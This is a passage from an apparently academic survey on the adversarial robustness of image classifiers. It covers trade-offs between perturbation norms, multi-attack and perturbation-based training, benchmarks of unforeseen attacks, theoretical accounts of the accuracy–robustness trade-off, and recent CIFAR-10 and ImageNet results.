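Tramèr and Boneh also prove that a classifier sometimes cannot resist one kind of change without being vulnerable to another. Their example has two classes, labelled −1 and +1. One strong feature, $x_0$, usually equals the label $y$. The other $d$ features are weak, and each follows a normal distribution with mean $y\eta$ and standard deviation 1.

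Take 10,000 weak features with $\eta = 0.02$. A single one is nearly useless, but for class +1 their sum averages 200 with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right class about 98% of the time. Now consider two attackers:

- An L-infinity attacker with a budget of $2\eta = 0.04$ can shift every weak feature and move the average sum from 200 to −200. The strong feature hardly changes.
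- An L1 attacker with a total budget of 2 can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1. Spending the whole budget on the weak features would move their sum by only 2.

A classifier that relies on the strong feature therefore resists the L-infinity attacker, and one that relies on the sum resists the L1 attacker. No combination of the two does well against both. If $R_\infty(f)$ and $R_1(f)$ are the error rates of a classifier $f$ under the two attacks, then for every $f$

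$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[R_\infty(f) + R_1(f)\right] \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

which is no better than always guessing the same class. To see why, let the L-infinity attacker shift the weak features of a +1 example, so that they look like those of class −1. Let the L1 attacker flip the strong feature of a −1 example. The two altered examples now follow exactly the same distribution, although their correct labels differ, so whatever answer a classifier gives is wrong for one of them.

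A similar theorem covers rotations and shifts. Suppose the features form an image and the strong feature is one pixel. Moving the image hides that pixel among the weak ones, so a classifier has to ignore it to resist the movement, which leaves it vulnerable to the L-infinity attacker. In this case the average error can fall slightly below one half, but the gap shrinks as the number of positions grows.

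The proofs apply to artificial data, with perturbation budgets chosen to produce the conflict. Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that results on such simple distributions don't necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. Experiments are needed to measure how severe the conflict is for real images.

### Training on several kinds of change

Suppose $S_1, \dots, S_n$ are the sets of changes that $n$ kinds of attack allow. Tramèr and Boneh trained networks with two objectives:

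$$\text{average: } \min_\theta \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \max_{\delta \in S_k} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right], \qquad \text{worst case: } \min_\theta \mathbb{E}\left[\max_k \max_{\delta \in S_k} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

For each image, the average objective trains on one adversarial example of every kind, while the worst-case objective trains only on the one with the highest loss. The worst case matters more for security because an attacker can choose the kind of change that works best on each image.

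The table gives accuracy in per cent when the attacker may make that choice. The column for separate networks gives the highest accuracy one network could reach if it matched a specialist on every kind of change. The last column gives accuracy against an attacker who mixes two kinds, for example by using half the allowed rotation and half the allowed pixel change.

| Dataset and changes | Trained on L-infinity only | Trained on the worst case | Limit from separate networks | Worst-case training, mixed attack |
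|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L-infinity and rotation or shift | 0.2 | 83.8 | 91.4 | 62.6 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity and rotation or shift | 8.7 | 65.7 | 71.0 | 56.0 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity and L1 | 16.4 | 61.1 | 66.2 | 58.0 |

Joint training provides most of the robustness that L-infinity training alone lacks, with a remaining loss of five to eight points. This trade-off is far milder than the one in the artificial example. But the mixed attack lowers accuracy by another 21 points on MNIST, even though each component uses only part of its budget.

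Mixing attacks from two norms does much less harm. It does no extra harm to a linear classifier, because the effects add up, so half of one attack plus half of another can't do more damage than the stronger attack in full. The effects of rotations and pixel changes don't combine in this way.

When Tramèr and Boneh trained a network on L-infinity, L1 and L2 attacks together on MNIST, its accuracy against the worst of the three was only about 50%, partly because of gradient masking. The network again learned to ignore dark pixels, which stops L-infinity attacks but keeps the gradient from revealing the larger changes that an L1 or L2 attacker can make. The L1 and L2 attacks used in training therefore failed, which lowered the loss but left the network vulnerable to attacks that don't use gradients.

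This is the same degenerate solution as in 2017, but with multi-step attacks. Oddly, when networks were trained only on L1 or only on L2 attacks, gradient descent seemed to find truly robust networks, although a masking network would have had a lower training loss.

Training against every kind of attack also multiplies the computation. *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (2020) proposes sampling one kind at a time, on the conjecture that training needs to cover all the kinds but not all at once. In 2020, Pratyush Maini, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter instead proposed multi steepest descent (MSD), a single attack that computes one candidate move for each norm at every step and keeps the one that raises the loss most.

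### Averaging specialist networks

Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, train a separate network for each task, such as resisting L-infinity attacks or resisting L2 attacks, and merge their parameters into one global set. The networks all have the same architecture. After every update, the program moves the global parameters slightly towards a weighted average of the networks' parameters. Once the networks are well trained, it copies the global parameters back to all of them every five passes through the data to keep them from drifting too far apart.

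The table shows accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-18, with budgets of 8/255 for L-infinity and 128/255 for L2.

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack, L-infinity | AutoAttack, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L-infinity only | 84.3 | 44.4 | 57.0 |
| Both norms, average objective | 85.6 | 39.5 | 61.3 |
| MSD | 82.9 | 46.1 | 59.0 |
| Generalist, both norms | 86.9 | 46.2 | 65.1 |
| Generalist, both norms and clean images | 88.0 | 43.2 | 63.4 |

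With two specialists, the method is six points more accurate than MSD under L2 attacks and no less accurate under L-infinity attacks. On ImageNet, its advantage over ordinary PGD training is less than two points in either norm. Wang and colleagues also report a "union" score of 55.7% for the two-norm version, but this is the average of the two AutoAttack results. If an attacker can choose the norm for each image, accuracy is at most 46.2%, the lower of those two results.

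Training included both norms, so these results show a better compromise between known attacks. To test unfamiliar changes, Wang and colleagues used corrupted images, with effects such as blur and altered brightness. The version with three specialists classified 77.8% of heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 75.2% for PGD training. No attacker chose those corruptions to cause mistakes, so the test provides little evidence about unfamiliar attacks.

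### Attacks that training never included

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-UA, a benchmark of attacks that defenders are asked not to train on. One attack adds snowflakes and uses gradients to choose their brightness and direction. Others add fog, warp the image, or alter the frequencies that JPEG files store. Kang and colleagues adversarially trained 48 networks on 100 ImageNet classes and scored each against every attack. A score of 100 means a network does as well as the best networks trained against that attack.

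Here are the scores for networks trained on L-infinity attacks, with budgets in units of 1/255:

| Training budget | None | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score against L-infinity | 7.3 | 46.4 | 59.8 | 72.1 | 82.6 | 89.1 | 88.1 |
| Average score, six unforeseen attacks | 14.0 | 30.7 | 36.9 | 42.3 | 42.2 | 37.5 | 31.8 |

Training against L-infinity attacks also helps against unfamiliar ones at budgets up to 4. Beyond 8, that benefit shrinks while the L-infinity score keeps rising, so a developer who tested only against L-infinity attacks would choose a network that is less robust to unfamiliar ones. Training on L2 attacks did better, with an average of 50.7. Training on both norms raised the average to 50.9 but took twice the computation.

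In the 2023 revision of their 2019 paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark with eight main attacks and used plain accuracy as the score. The table shows some of their ImageNet results in per cent. DINOv2 and ConvNeXt-V2 are large modern networks that were first trained on big image collections without labels and had no adversarial training.

| Network | Clean | L-infinity, 4/255 | Average, eight unforeseen attacks |
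|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| ResNet-50, trained on L-infinity | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 |
| ResNet-50, trained on L2 | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 |
| Vision transformer, trained on L-infinity | 76.8 | 57.1 | 25.8 |
| ConvNeXt-V2, large | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 |
| DINOv2, large | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 |

For a given architecture, adversarial training clearly helps against unforeseen attacks. But ConvNeXt-V2 does better against them than either adversarially trained ResNet-50, despite having no L-infinity robustness. The models also have very different weaknesses that the averages don't show. Against an attack that overlays coloured polygons, DINOv2 keeps 46.2% accuracy and the adversarially trained transformer only 8.1%. Against an attack that changes JPEG frequencies, the transformer keeps 52.6% and DINOv2 14.3%.

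One way to prepare for unknown attacks is to train on a broader set of changes. Cassidy Laidlaw, Sahil Singla and Soheil Feizi introduced perceptual adversarial training in 2020, which limits an estimate of how different the altered image looks to a person from the original. The estimate compares the two images' activations in the hidden layers of a classifier, so it can allow large changes in pixel values if the picture looks much the same. On a 100-class version of the benchmark, Kaufmann and colleagues found that this method reached an average accuracy of 26.2%, compared with 22.6% for the best training on a single norm. Adding a penalty on variation in the network's high-level features raised the average to 29.5%.

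They also report that the noise-generating method from *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* raised accuracy on the CIFAR-10 version from 21.4% to 51.1%. The true gain is probably smaller, because elsewhere they list 45.8% for a network trained on L2 attacks alone.

### What a small-norm test is worth

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues wrote that their results suggested "secure neural networks are within reach". Critics object that real attackers don't keep their changes within a norm bound. Kang and colleagues give the example of online advertisers, who alter the pixels of their adverts to get past ad blockers trained on the previous generation. Tramèr and colleagues say that L-infinity robustness is not an end goal for security, and leave open whether anyone could list all the kinds of change that matter.

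The case for small-norm tests is that they are precise and that failing them is hard to excuse. Nobody has a formal definition of "looks the same to a person", as Engstrom and colleagues point out, but two images that differ very little in every pixel do look the same. An attacker who can make larger changes can also make these small ones, so a network that fails the test is insecure against anyone who can edit its input directly, however well it classifies images with snow or fog.

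By that argument, the L-infinity test is necessary only when attackers can edit the pixels. Someone who can only tilt an object in front of a camera can't change each pixel by a chosen amount of up to 4/255, so a search over rotations is the better first test for that threat. Passing the L-infinity test is little evidence that a network will withstand that search. The MNIST network had 91.4% accuracy on the L-infinity test and 0.2% on the search.

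## Must a robust classifier be less accurate?

For some kinds of data, a robust classifier has to be less accurate on clean inputs, but nobody has proved that this is true of photographs. Adversarial training usually does lower clean accuracy. Researchers have attributed the loss to the data, the type of model, the number of training examples and the training method. Of these causes, only the data would make the loss permanent.

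### The loss to be explained

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained versions of a CIFAR-10 network with PGD at different L-infinity budgets, then attacked each version at its training budget. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Training budget | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2 | – |
| 2/255 | 89.6 | 69.9 |
| 4/255 | 86.5 | 57.8 |
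| 8/255 | 79.6 | 41.9 |

Using clean examples for half of each training batch didn't remove the tradeoff. At a budget of 8/255, it raised clean accuracy to 84.7% but lowered robust accuracy to 37.6%. On MNIST, clean accuracy fell much less, from 99.3% to 97.4% at a budget of 0.3, and it didn't fall at 0.1.

*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers trained without adversarial examples and found that the more accurate ones were easier to fool. On one of its fitted curves, the perturbation needed to fool a network falls from about 0.033 to 0.016 as accuracy rises from 70% to 80%. The networks also differ in architecture, so the comparison can't show that accuracy itself made them easier to fool.

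### Data that force a choice

Tsipras and colleagues argue that the conflict can lie in the data. Their example has two classes, $y = -1$ and $y = +1$, and the same ingredients as the one that Tramèr and Boneh used for conflicts between norms:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$$

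The first feature is again strong but sometimes wrong, and the other $d$ are weak.

With $p = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, the average of the weak features for class +1 has a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the right class 99.87% of the time. An attacker who lowers every weak feature by 0.06 moves that mean to −0.03, and accuracy falls to 0.13%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, because a shift of 0.06 can't turn +1 into −1.

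Could a cleverer combination of the features get close to both 99.87% and 95%? Tsipras and colleagues prove that it couldn't. If a classifier's clean error is at most $\delta$ and the budget is at least $2\eta$, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p = 0.95$ the multiplier is 19, so a classifier with 1% clean error has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 4% clean error has at most 76%. At 5% clean error the limit is 95%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches that limit, so the bound is tight there.

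The proof rests on the 5% of inputs whose strong feature points to the wrong class. A classifier has to follow the weak features to get these right, and if its clean error is 1%, it can get at most a fifth of them wrong. The attacker shifts every weak feature by $2\eta$ towards the other class, which gives the weak features exactly the distribution they have in that class. The 95% of inputs whose strong feature was right now look just like inputs from the other class whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier therefore follows the weak features and misclassifies at least four-fifths of them, so its accuracy under attack is at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%.

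The theorem covers every classifier, however complicated and however much data it was trained on. But it assumes a strong feature that is sometimes wrong, since with $p = 1$ that feature would give perfect accuracy under any attack. It also assumes an attack budget large enough to make the weak features of one class look like those of the other. With a shift of 0.015 per feature, the average of the weak features would still be right 93% of the time.

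Tsipras and colleagues prove that on these data, for slightly larger $\eta$, ordinary training of one type of linear classifier gives over 99% clean accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training makes the same classifier ignore the weak features, so both accuracies equal $p$. The team saw something similar in linear classifiers trained to tell handwritten fives from sevens. The ordinary classifier used even pixels that were barely correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one gave no weight to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold set by the budget.

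One objection is that people recognise objects accurately and aren't fooled by tiny changes, so a classifier can be both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people make more mistakes than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks also use fragile features that people ignore.

### Classes that lie far apart

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) looked for the conflict in real images by measuring how far apart the classes are. They call data $r$-separated if any two examples from different classes are at least $2r$ apart. The table gives the smallest L-infinity distances they found between classes. Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's classes into a few broad ones, such as "dog" and "bird".

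| Dataset | Between training images of different classes | From a test image to a training image of another class | Attack budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

They left out a few duplicated or very noisy images. Every distance is more than twice the budget, and on MNIST this would still be true at the more usual budget of 0.3.

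They then prove that separated classes allow a classifier to be both accurate and robust. For each class $i$, compute a score from the distance between the input and the nearest member of that class, and predict the class with the lowest score:

$$f_i(x) = \frac{\mathrm{dist}(x, \text{class } i)}{r}$$

An unaltered input scores 0 for its own class and at least 2 for every other. Moving the input changes each distance by at most the size of the move. On CIFAR-10, $r$ is about 0.106, so a perturbation of 0.031 changes each score by at most 0.29. The correct class then scores at most 0.29 and the others at least 1.71, so the prediction stays correct. The classifier is robust because its scores change slowly near the data, a property called local Lipschitzness.

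Computing these scores, however, requires knowing every image that could ever belong to each class. With only a training set, one can only measure the distance to the nearest training image. The measurements show that test images aren't close to training images of the wrong class, but not that they are closer to those of the right one. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements on finite datasets don't imply perfect accuracy and robustness on new data. They also built networks that were both accurate and robust on some of these datasets, which shows that a network can represent such a classifier, but they leave open how to train one with existing methods.

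The measurements are also weak evidence against a conflict in the data, because a sample from the example by Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test, even though no classifier for those data is both very accurate and robust. In a sample of 50,000 inputs, any two from opposite classes would almost certainly differ by more than 3, which is 50 times the budget of 0.06, in at least one of the 10,000 weak features. One large difference is enough to put two inputs far apart in L-infinity, and inputs with thousands of values nearly always have one.

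Yang and colleagues object that the classes in the example aren't truly separated, since a normal distribution has no limits and the two classes overlap. That is correct, but the overlap would never show up in a dataset of realistic size, so measuring a dataset of photographs can't rule out overlap between their classes either.

### Natural error and boundary error

In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) split a classifier's robust error into two parts:

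$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) = R_{\text{nat}}(f) + R_{\text{bdy}}(f)$$

The natural error, $R_{\text{nat}}$, is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without an attack. The boundary error, $R_{\text{bdy}}$, is the share that it gets right but that a permitted perturbation can push across its decision boundary. The wide PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues was 87.3% accurate on clean images and 45.8% accurate under PGD. Its natural error was 12.7% and its boundary error was at least 41.5%, for a total of at least 54.2%.

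The equation holds for every classifier, and both terms could be zero, so it doesn't by itself imply a trade-off. To show that the terms can conflict, Zhang and colleagues divide the line from 0 to 1 into stripes of width $\epsilon$ that belong alternately to two classes. The most accurate classifier follows the stripes and has no natural error, but every point lies within $\epsilon$ of a neighbouring stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a natural error of 50% but no boundary error, so its robust error is lower, at 50%.

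This example is harsher than the one with weak features but less relevant, because an attacker who moves a point into the next stripe changes its correct label. Researchers choose perturbation budgets for images so that the label stays the same.

The split led to a training method, TRADES, which has one term for each kind of error. In its version for many classes, it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} D\big(p_\theta(x),\, p_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\right]$$

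where $p_\theta(x)$ is the list of class probabilities and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two such lists differ. The first term asks for the right label on the clean image. The second asks for the same answer on the altered image, whether or not that answer is right. A larger $\beta$ favours robustness.

TRADES reached about 57% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, against about 47% for earlier defences, although Rice and colleagues later matched it by stopping plain PGD training early. TRADES has a weakness when there are many classes. *THAT* (2021) points out that classes with almost no probability then account for most of the second term of the TRADES loss.

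Yang and colleagues tested the effect of raising $\beta$ from 1 to 6. On Restricted ImageNet, clean accuracy fell from 92.3% to 88.9%, while accuracy under ten steps of PGD rose from 79.9% to 82.1%. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from 43.7% to 48.6%, and clean accuracy fell by only half a point. Training on CIFAR-10 with $\beta = 1$ had therefore not found the best available compromise, and some of the apparent trade-off in such results may be due to poor training.

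### Too few examples

Robust learning can need far more data than ordinary learning. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues prove this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) for two classes whose inputs are normally distributed around opposite centres, $\theta^*$ and $-\theta^*$, in $d$ dimensions. They set the noise so that one training example is enough for a clean error below 1%.

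The following case shows why one training example isn't enough for robustness. Suppose each input has 10,000 values, each with a mean of +1 or −1, depending on the class, and a standard deviation of 5. A simple linear classifier uses its one training example as its weights, so each weight is the correct value, 1, plus noise of about 5. When the classifier adds up the weighted values of a new input, this noise mostly cancels. For an input from class +1, the score averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the classifier is almost always right.

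An attacker can stop the noise in the weights from cancelling. As with any linear classifier, the best attack lowers the score by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, and the noise makes the weights large. Their absolute values add up to about 40,700, so an attack with $\epsilon = 0.25$ lowers the score by about 10,200, and the classifier is wrong about half the time. Averaging four training examples halves the noise, so the same attack lowers the score by only about 5,400, and the classifier is right on over 99% of inputs.

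Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning algorithm can avoid the need for extra data in this setting. The number of examples, $n$, that robust learning requires satisfies

$$c\,\frac{\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d} \;\le\; n \;\le\; c'\,\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

for some constants $c$ and $c'$ and budgets up to 1/4. If the number of input values goes up a hundredfold, the number of examples has to go up about tenfold.

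The result depends on the type of data. In a second model, every input value is either +1 or −1, as in a digit image with only black and white pixels. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each value needs no more examples than ordinary learning does. This is consistent with how easily rounding protects MNIST networks.

Schmidt and colleagues had noticed that a PGD-trained network classified attacked CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly but was only 47% accurate on attacked test images. Their theorem may explain that gap. It doesn't explain why adversarial training makes a network worse on clean images, because in their mathematical model one training example is enough for low clean error, and with enough data a classifier can become robust without losing accuracy on clean images.

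In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) study clean error in linear regression without noise, where the true rule is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Even in this setting, adding correctly labelled examples can increase a model's clean error.

Their smallest example has three input values. Suppose the correct output is $x_1 + \theta_3 x_3$, so that $x_2$ doesn't matter, and the only training example is (0, 0, 1). This example determines only $\theta_3$. Among weights that fit the data, the learning rule picks the smallest, so it sets the other two to zero. Now add the example (1, 1, 0), whose correct output is 1. The smallest weights that fit it are ½ for $x_1$ and ½ for $x_2$. The first weight is now closer to its correct value of 1, but the second, which was correctly 0, is now wrong.

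Whether this helps depends on how much each input varies in the data. If the average square of $x_1$ is 1 and that of $x_2$ is 10, the expected squared error goes from

$$1^2 \times 1 = 1 \quad\text{to}\quad \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 \times 1 + \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 \times 10 = 2.75$$

One more example, such as (1, 0, 0), would determine both weights and bring the error to zero. So the damage comes from having too few examples and choosing among the models that fit them by a rule that doesn't suit the data. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the extra examples do no harm if the inputs vary equally in all directions.

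Curve fitting gives a more intuitive picture of how robust training can reduce accuracy. In this example, the true function is a staircase, and ordinary training on a few points fits a straight line that is roughly right everywhere. If the curve must also be flat around each training point, it bends to follow the steps there but swings far from the true function where there are no training points.

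Robust self-training can repair this loss of accuracy by using unlabelled data. An ordinary model first labels a large set of new inputs, and then a second model trains for robustness on both the original examples and the newly labelled ones. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) reports that this mostly removes the loss in the staircase problem. For noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the second model's clean error is no higher than the first's, and that its robust error equals its clean error.

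Robust self-training with 500,000 unlabelled images raised a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy from 87.3% to 91.8% and its accuracy under PGD from 45.8% to 58.5%. An ordinary network that used the same unlabelled images reached 96.4% on clean images, so the robust network was still nearly five points less accurate on them.

### Models that are too simple or too small

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, assumes that robust classifiers exist, because people seem to be robust, and asks whether robust classifiers have to be more complicated than ordinary ones. In the first of two examples, each input value equals the label, +1 or −1, with probability 0.51 and the opposite of the label otherwise. The attacker may change each value by ½.

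With 40,000 values, the sum for class +1 averages 800 with a standard deviation of 200, so its sign is almost always right. An attacker who can change each value by ½ can move that sum by 20,000. A linear classifier that uses only one value would resist this attack, because a change of ½ can't flip the value's sign, but it would be right only 51% of the time. Nakkiran proves that any classifier that adds up a chosen set of the values must have high robust error if its clean error is low. Rounding each value to +1 or −1 before adding removes this conflict because it undoes every permitted change, so the trade-off here comes from using a linear classifier, not from the data.

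Rounding takes little computation, but the second example shows that robustness can require much more. The input contains a string of random bits, $z$, and one extra value that faintly reveals the label. The label is also a function of the bits, $g(z)$, but this function is so hard to compute that no reasonably fast program does much better than guessing. An ordinary classifier reads the extra value and is always right. An attacker can erase that value, so a robust classifier has to compute $g(z)$, which takes time exponential in the number of bits. Nakkiran concedes that such a function is unlikely to occur in nature, and suggests using one that is merely too hard for networks of a given size.

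A related result concerns the number of parameters. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measure robustness by a function's Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which its output can change as the input moves in a straight line. They prove that if a model with $p$ parameters fits $n$ noisy training examples in $d$ dimensions, and its average squared error is lower than the noise variance $\sigma^2$ by some amount $\gamma$, then, leaving out logarithmic factors,

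$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

The reason is that a smooth function of high-dimensional data stays near its average almost everywhere, so it is very unlikely to match random labels. For a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ on $d$-dimensional data, the chance of matching all $n$ labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ meaningfully different functions, so one of them is likely to fit all the labels only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$.

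MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels. By this formula, a smooth fit needs about 47 million parameters, while a model with 60,000 parameters would have to be about 28 times steeper. Bubeck and Sellke think the true dimension is lower than the pixel count, between 15 and 150, which reduces the estimate to between one and ten million parameters. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, networks became robust somewhere between 200,000 and three million parameters. For ImageNet, the same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robust networks of the time had at most about a billion. Bubeck and Sellke call these comparisons "highly speculative", with good reason, since the theorem concerns L2 changes and training error while the experiments measured L-infinity attacks on test images.

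The law also applies only to models that fit the noise in their labels, so it need not apply when training stops before that point. Bubeck and Sellke connect this with the success of early stopping.

The law assumes that smooth functions stay as close to their average as they do on Gaussian data, and later work has tested how much the law depends on this assumption. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) removes it, but one version of the resulting bound no longer contains the factor $d$. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) allows data on which smooth functions stray from their average more often. The original bound still holds for models that aren't too large for their training set. For larger models it weakens, and a smooth fit might need only about $n\sqrt{d}$ parameters, which for MNIST would be 1.7 million. Peter also constructs data for which this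 weaker bound can't be improved for extremely large models.

A robust classifier must be large enough, but size alone doesn't guarantee robustness. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues on a type of model that stays non-robust no matter how many parameters it has.

### How far the best boundary has to move

In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, published in October, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) work out how different the most robust classifier would be from the most accurate one if neither data nor model size were a limit. They consider two classes, allow every possible classifier, and compare the decision boundary of the most accurate one with that of the classifier that makes the fewest errors under attack.

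The distance between the two boundaries is at most a constant times $\epsilon$ if the first boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ if it has corners. Examples in the paper indicate that neither rate can be improved. The theorem assumes that the classes' probabilities vary continuously and cross at a definite rate at the boundary. Inputs near the boundary are then almost equally likely to belong to either class, so a small shift reduces accuracy only slightly.

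Morris and colleagues contrast their result with the example by Tsipras and colleagues, which they describe as a limit on linear classifiers. The theorem behind that example covers every classifier, but the two results are compatible. In the smooth case, the constant in Morris and colleagues' guarantee typically grows in proportion to the number of input values. With a budget of 0.06 and 10,000 features, the guarantee is too loose to rule out a conflict between accuracy and robustness. The striped example by Zhang and colleagues falls outside the guarantee for a different reason. Its stripes get narrower as the budget shrinks, while Morris and colleagues keep the data fixed.

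The paper extends the guarantee to finite training sets, but the number of examples needed grows like $\epsilon^{-Cd}$, with $C$ between 1.5 and 3. This makes the extension purely theoretical for images. Even with ten-dimensional data, a budget of $\epsilon = 0.03$ and $C = 2$, it would require about $10^{30}$ examples.

### Blaming the training method

Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods. Their main evidence is the large gap between training and test results. A PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network classified about 93% of attacked training images correctly but only 43.5% of attacked test images. They also tried dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. On CIFAR-10 this raised the robust accuracy of TRADES with $\beta = 6$ from 48.6% to 52.3% and hardly changed its clean accuracy. The robust network with the best clean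 accuracy in that comparison reached 86.4%, still more than seven points below ordinary training.

Better training helps, but these experiments leave most of the loss in clean accuracy unexplained. Schmidt and colleagues would also expect a shortage of data to produce a large gap between training and test results, so the gap doesn't show that the algorithm is the cause.

In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) still describe the trade-off between accuracy and robustness as persistent. When they adversarially trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, 5% of its parameters received 67.7% of the total gradient. Updating only such high-gradient parameters, and leaving the rest as ordinary training had set them, made the network slightly more robust than updating every parameter. They argue that this also eases the trade-off because it changes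 the original network less.

The evidence does not show that robustness has its own small set of parameters. Setting the chosen 5% of parameters to zero cut robust accuracy from 43.6% to 3.7%, but it also cut clean accuracy from 85.0% to 29.8%, so those parameters matter for ordinary classification too.

### What more data would do

The explanations differ in what they predict for a training set of unlimited size:

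| Result | Where the limit lies | With unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues | The data | Remains |
| Zhang and colleagues, stripes | The data | Remains |
| Nakkiran | The class of models | Remains for simple models |
| Bubeck and Sellke | The number of parameters | Grows, since more examples need more parameters |
| Schmidt and colleagues | The number of examples | Disappears |
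| Raghunathan and colleagues | The number of examples and the learning rule | Disappears |
| Morris and colleagues | The budget | Shrinks to a shift that depends on the budget |

Experiments that vary the size of the training set should therefore help to decide between the two explanations, but the two main experiments support different ones. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when they used few MNIST images, but reduced it as they added more. They took this as support for a conflict between accuracy and robustness in the data. Raghunathan and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 the gap in clean accuracy shrank as they added labelled images, and they took this as a sign that enough images would close it.

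Both groups could be right about what they saw. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a proof by Min and colleagues (2020) that, in simple models with a weak attacker, the accuracy gap first grows with the number of examples and then shrinks to zero. If the attacker is strong enough to change the correct answer, the gap never closes. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, too few for either group to see whether the gap would eventually close.

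## How far have data, scale and better training narrowed the gap?

On CIFAR-10, the best robust networks have closed more than two-thirds of the gap in clean accuracy and more than half the gap in robust accuracy since 2017. Much of the gain came from training on millions of computer-generated images. The remaining gap is wider on ImageNet, and further gains on both datasets take a lot of computation.

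### The best results so far

The public ranking at RobustBench has no entries newer than 2024 and doesn't include the most robust CIFAR-10 network here, which comes from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025). For comparison, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the highest published accuracies of ordinary networks. All figures are percentages.

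| Dataset and budget | Network | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD-trained, 2017 | 87.1 | 44.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Top of the ranking, 2024 | 93.7 | 73.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Vision transformer, 2025 | 95.8 | 75.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Best ordinary network | 99.5 | – |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Early adversarially trained network | 63.4 | 27.6 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Highest AutoAttack score in the ranking, 2024 | 78.8 | 62.1 |
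| ImageNet | Best ordinary network | 91.0 | – |

Bunzel gives only clean accuracy for the ordinary networks, but their robust accuracy is probably close to zero. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench scores 94.8% on clean images and 0.0% under attack.

The 62.1% for ImageNet may be too high. That network includes MeanSparse, an operation added after training to suppress small variations in a network's internal features. On CIFAR-10, a network with MeanSparse scored 75.3% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first. An attack that used a smooth approximation of the operation when computing gradients lowered this to 73.1%, slightly below the 73.7% the same network scored without MeanSparse. The attack lowered a second network's score from 72.1% to 68.9%, also below the 71.1% it scored without the operation. The apparent gains therefore came from gradient masking, and the ImageNet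 score may be inflated for the same reason.

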